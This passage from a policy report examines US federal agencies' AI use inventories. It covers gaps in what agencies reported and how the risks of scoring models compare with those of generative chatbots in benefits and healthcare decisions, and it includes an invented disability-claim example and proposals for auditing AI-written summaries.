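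These figures measure what agencies reported, which may differ from what they did. VA completed most of its answers after the April deadline, too late to be included in the file that Das and colleagues used. But even when agencies reported training, they did not say what operators learned about interpreting or overriding a score.

Some changes in the answers depended more on the agency than on the tool. The Justice Department left many questions blank in 2024 and answered them in 2025, while VA did the reverse. More complete forms did not always contain more information. Blank answers about which demographic variables a model used fell from 57.6% to 34.5%, but the number of entries that named a variable also fell, from 65 to 36. Some other entries contained a general assurance of compliance with the law.

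The inventory entry for VA's Care Assessment Needs score, which predicts hospitalization and death, had been one of the more detailed. In 2025 VA left blank the fields about the score's data and demographic variables, which it had previously filled in, with no sign that the score itself had changed. It also dropped its statement that the tool involved no personally identifiable information, which was hard to believe because the score uses individual patients' medical records. The inventory has no routine check that would catch a wrong answer.

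In its 2024 entry for the Hurricane Score, ICE listed two risks, false positives and bias, and described a process for contesting the result. In the 2025 entry, ICE listed only false positives and said that the law precluded an appeal. It also dropped country of origin from the list of demographic variables. ICE may have changed the model or only the description, and the entry doesn't show which. Someone who read only the 2025 version would not know that anything had changed.

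OMB also removed some useful questions from the 2025 form. In 2024 it had asked whether a tool's documentation was available for review, and only 17.2% of entries reported complete documentation. It had also asked whether the AI could act without direct human involvement. Without these questions, the public can't use the 2025 form to see whether the answers have changed.

Das and colleagues recommend giving each tool a permanent identification number, recording every change, and stating a reason whenever a tool enters or leaves the top-risk category. These steps would take little effort compared with testing a model. They would let auditors find the tools whose safeguards had disappeared, but would not show whether a score was accurate.

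### The change to "super intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, ordering agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order keeps the existing legal definition and exempts old rules, contracts and grants. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

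The Commerce Department now calls its list the *Super Intelligence Use Cases Inventory*, but other agencies have been less consistent. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both the old and new terms on State and Energy department web pages in December.

The definition hasn't changed, so a two-factor formula that an agency fitted to old tax returns now officially counts as super intelligence. The safeguards in M-25-21 still apply, but anyone tracing a tool through the inventories will have to search under both names.

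## How do the risks of these tools differ from those of generative AI?

An agency can check a risk score most easily by comparing predictions with outcomes across thousands of cases, while generated text is easier to check one case at a time by comparing it with its source. Federal rules treat both tools as AI and apply the same safeguards, although the tools fail in different ways.

Generative tools are spreading quickly. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) counted 282 generative uses at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 32 in 2023. That was nearly half of the agencies' total increase of 539 AI uses. But agencies were still planning, buying or building 159 of the 282. About 61% were for internal support, such as drafting and summarizing, while 15% were for services to the public and 9% for health and medicine.

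### Checking a number and checking a paragraph

Kawamoto's *Technical Capabilities and Considerations for the Use of AI for SSA Disability* (2026), a set of workshop slides, includes a talk by Vincent Liu of Kaiser Permanente, a large private health system. Liu described how Kaiser tested a model that scores hospital patients on their risk of suddenly getting worse. Analysts ran it first on old records, then on live data to find faults and choose a threshold. Kaiser then introduced it at 19 hospitals in stages, which let researchers compare hospitals that had it with those still waiting. Across more than 500,000 hospital stays, the program was associated with a 16% lower risk of death within 30 days. That figure includes the effect of nurses responding to the alerts.

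Evaluators can rarely test generated text against a single right answer. Two good summaries of the same file can differ in every sentence, and a chatbot may write a different one each time. Liu added that the quality of the output depends on how the user words the request, and that vendors keep changing the models. Kaiser therefore checks AI-drafted medical notes with independent quality ratings, surveys and feedback from clinicians.

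Fluent text can also contain false statements, known as hallucinations. VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) cites a study of AI-written clinical notes in which 1.5% of sentences were hallucinated and 3.5% of the relevant source sentences were missing. The researchers rated 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions as major, meaning they could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. At those rates, five 30-sentence notes would contain an average of one major hallucination. Newer models probably do better, since Kawamoto reports that developers have greatly reduced the problem in recent months.

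Anyone with time to read the original can find the mistakes in a summary, such as a missing test result, just as they can with the coding of injury reports. A fraud score can't be checked this way.

### Where the tools get their knowledge

The model behind Quick Disability Determinations, which fast-tracks disability claims, was trained on the application forms of millions of earlier claimants. The Social Security Administration (2024) says it routinely refines the model to reflect recent applications. The Census Bureau similarly used past responses to train BEACON, a tool that suggests industry codes to businesses filling in the Economic Census. *Complementarity, Augmentation, or Substitutivity?* (Resh, Ming and colleagues, 2025) reports that businesses used BEACON more than half a million times during the 2022 census.

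Generative models often learn from text and images on the internet. More than half of the 12 agencies GAO interviewed mainly buy their generative tools. SSA gave its staff a chatbot that uses an OpenAI model and isn't tailored to the agency's data, according to Briefly's *SSA is rolling out a new chatbot for employees*.

A model trained on an agency's records can repeat the agency's old mistakes, but analysts can search the records for those mistakes. A general chatbot might describe as current a rule that the Social Security Administration abolished years ago, and staff could not search the training data for the source. If the vendor replaces the model, the agency's earlier tests may no longer apply.

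Staff can reduce these problems by giving the chatbot the relevant documents along with the question, as VA clinicians do. The chatbot then depends less on what it learned in training, but it can still misstate or omit part of a document.

### One task or hundreds

A disability score has one use, so its developers know what to test. VA staff, however, found their own uses for the two general chatbots the department gave them, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Two employees built an app for sharing prompts, the instructions that users type. The inspector general found 135 prompts in the app and classified 79 as clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarizing patient care.

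VA does not review these prompts or the text they produce, and it can't measure how widely clinicians use the chatbots for patient care. One of its AI leaders told the inspectors that the tools were "not purpose-built as clinical solutions".

Open-ended use also creates a privacy risk, because an employee can paste almost anything into a chatbot. All 12 agencies in GAO's report restrict the use of generative AI in some way. DHS and the General Services Administration, for example, allow only publicly available information in commercial tools.

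### Two ways to fail the same claimant

Suppose a cook with advanced kidney failure applies to SSA for disability benefits and writes only "kidney trouble" on the form. Her medical records run to 400 pages, and a blood test on page 212 shows how little kidney function she has left.

That page matters because SSA can't accept her word or a diagnosis alone as proof that she has an impairment. It needs objective evidence, such as a laboratory result, from a doctor or another approved professional, according to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Medical Record in the Context of Social Security* (2026).

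The fast-lane model gives her a low score because it uses only the vague application, so she waits months for a decision that could have taken weeks. Suppose an examiner also asks a chatbot to summarize her records, and the summary omits the blood test. The examiner is in a hurry, doesn't open the file and denies the claim for lack of evidence.

| | Score is too low | Summary omits the test |
|---|---|---|
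| Harm | A long wait | A wrongful refusal |
| Could she notice? | Probably not, because nobody tells her the score | Yes, if the refusal letter says that the file contains no test results |
| How could SSA notice? | Compare the scores of all claims with the final decisions and waiting times | Compare a random sample of summaries with the files |
| What would SSA need? | Stored scores and outcomes | A record of which summaries a chatbot wrote |

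The low score is likely to be part of a pattern, because the model will underrate other people who fill in the form the same way. An analyst could find that pattern without rereading any files. The chatbot, by contrast, might summarize the next file correctly, or even the same file if the examiner asked again. The claimant is more likely than SSA's analysts to catch the chatbot's error, but only if she is well enough to read the letter and appeal.

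This example is invented, and SSA is not known to have refused a claim in this way. But the agency plans to use AI to improve several of its claim-processing systems, including one that analyzes medical language, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*.

Generated text can also enter the file before SSA receives it. Liu reported that about two-thirds of hospitals that use Epic, a common medical records system, have AI "scribes" that listen to appointments and draft the notes. An examiner who reads all 400 pages could still rely on an exam finding that the scribe hallucinated and the doctor failed to correct. SSA sponsored the National Academies workshop to explore how such tools affect the records it receives.

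### Problems that both kinds share

Automation bias affects users of both kinds of tool. Officials at NASA and the Department of Defense told GAO that generative AI can give users a false sense of certainty. A wrong summary may be more convincing than a wrong score because it can include details such as a date and a dosage.

Both kinds of tools can also be hard to explain. Brookings points out that when an AI system suggests denying someone a benefit, auditors may be unable to reconstruct the reasoning. A chatbot can write an explanation on request, but that explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the chatbot reached its answer.

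Both kinds of tool can also make more errors for some groups than for others. Officials at five of the 12 agencies GAO reviewed said that generative AI could produce biased or hallucinated output. Analysts can't compare a chatbot's false positive rates between groups, as they can with a score, but they could submit the same file many times, changing only the claimant's name, and compare the summaries. This test could reveal bias in that task but would reveal little about bias in the tool's other uses.

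Agencies depend on vendors for older tools as well as generative ones. Brookings found that contractors had helped develop 72% of the deployed uses in the 2025 inventory for which agencies reported who built the tool. But a contractor can build a scoring model from the agency's own records, and the agency can keep a copy that doesn't change until someone refits it. It is harder to keep a fixed copy of a chatbot that runs on the vendor's computers.

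### Are scores the graver risk?

There is a strong argument that scores deserve more concern than chatbots. Scores help determine whom the government audits, detains or releases early from prison, while most uses of generative AI that GAO counted were for internal support. A badly chosen weight in a score also affects every case the same way. Das and colleagues add that tools for sorting cases shape the outcome before anyone reviews a case, even when a person makes the final decision.

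Researchers have measured some of the effects of the earlier tools, such as the fall in releases after ICE changed its detention tool. There is no comparable public measurement of how a federal chatbot has affected the people described in agency files.

A lack of documented harm is weak evidence that chatbots are safe, because agencies have barely looked for it. VA's safety reporting system receives about 180,000 reports of medical errors and near misses a year. The inspector general searched it for mentions of AI and found none. But the system had no category for AI, and the staff who file reports may not know that a chatbot wrote part of a record.

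Chatbots can also do harm on a large scale. In 2025, 37 of 45 agencies listed Microsoft Copilot among their commercial tools, so a flaw in that one product could affect much of the government.

For now, the argument is convincing for scores that affect people's freedom or income, but its strength depends on how agencies use each tool. A chatbot that summarizes evidence for a benefits examiner may matter more than a model that sorts mail.

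Adopting generative AI also doesn't remove the older risks. Kaiser plans to link its patient risk score to a generative tool that summarizes the patient's chart. If the score is wrong in 10% of cases and the summary is seriously wrong in 5%, and the errors are unrelated, 14.5% of cases will have at least one error, and the nurse or examiner has to watch for both kinds.

### Older methods in the 2025 inventory

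Agencies have not replaced their older tools with chatbots. The Social Security Administration has used such tools for more than 20 years, according to its *Super intelligence at Social Security*. Its 2025 inventory still included the fast-lane model and the two models used to find mistaken approvals and denials.

The 2025 form asked agencies to choose each tool's technique from a list. "Classical machine learning" covers established methods such as regression and random forests. Das and colleagues calculated how common the main techniques were in different fields.

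| Field | Leading technique | Share of entries |
|---|---|---|
| Science | Classical machine learning | 70.2% |
| Energy and environment | Classical machine learning | 54.4% |
| Cybersecurity | Classical machine learning | 53.8% |
| Information technology | Generative AI | 58.2% |
| Human resources | Generative AI | 57.8% |

These shares show that older methods are still common, but they don't show how many tools score people. For example, NASA's research projects make up much of the science category. The inventory also understates the use of chatbots, because agencies reported general commercial products in a separate file that did not describe individual uses. In that file, 86.7% of agencies said they used commercial AI to summarize long reports, up from 39.0% in 2024. The new format, which let an agency answer once for all its staff, may explain part of the rise.

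According to FedScoop, Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, told a conference that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

A tool's technique doesn't determine its level of risk. Government Executive (2026) found that predictive models and chatbots were common in both the high-impact and lower-impact parts of the inventory. VA's high-impact list includes a tool that summarizes clinical data and a voice bot for its call centers.

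### Do checks designed for scores fit generated text?

The strictest federal safeguards apply when a tool's output is a principal basis for a significant decision. An agency can tell whether a prison risk score meets that test because it knows what the score is for. The test is harder to apply to a general chatbot, which staff might use to write both meeting agendas and psychiatric notes.

VA did not classify either of its chatbots as high-impact, so it did not have to apply the testing and monitoring required for high-impact tools. It did give that label to Ambient AI Scribe, which drafts notes from recordings of appointments, but many of the prompts that staff shared had the chatbots do similar work. VA leaders compared the chatbots to search engines. The inspector general rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chatbot writes new text that can go into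 a patient's record.

VA's leaders had some support in federal policy. M-25-21, the memorandum that requires safeguards, also directs agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy, and one leader cited guidance to push risk management "down to the lowest reasonable level". A VA official told Nextgov that clinicians used AI only as a support tool and that staff always made the decisions about care (*VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*, 2026). That leaves clinicians to check the chatbot's output, though they may have used it to avoid reading the whole record.

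M-25-21 also requires every agency to write a policy on generative AI. Officials at six of the 12 agencies GAO reviewed said it was hard to keep such policies up to date. The *Phase One Report* (2025) of the Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Disability Benefits concluded that SSA's disability process needed more principles and guardrails.

The basic checks can work for generated text if agencies apply them to each task instead of to the chatbot as a whole. VA could approve a standard prompt for summarizing a patient's record, test it on files that experts have already summarized, and repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model. The inspector general's own team took a similar approach when it used Copilot to review interviews and documents. It used standard prompts that colleagues had evaluated and checked the results against the originals.

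An agency would still need to audit the text its staff use. If reviewers compared 400 randomly chosen summaries with the files and found serious mistakes in 20, they could estimate the error rate at 5%, with a likely range of about 3% to 7%. But they can't draw that sample unless the agency records which summaries a chatbot wrote, and VA had no way to identify AI-written records. Liu suggested a simple label for low-risk uses and a record of how a person reviewed and edited the text for high-risk ones.

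VA agreed to add AI to its safety reporting and to write rules for testing and monitoring chatbots in clinical use. It aims to finish by April 2027.
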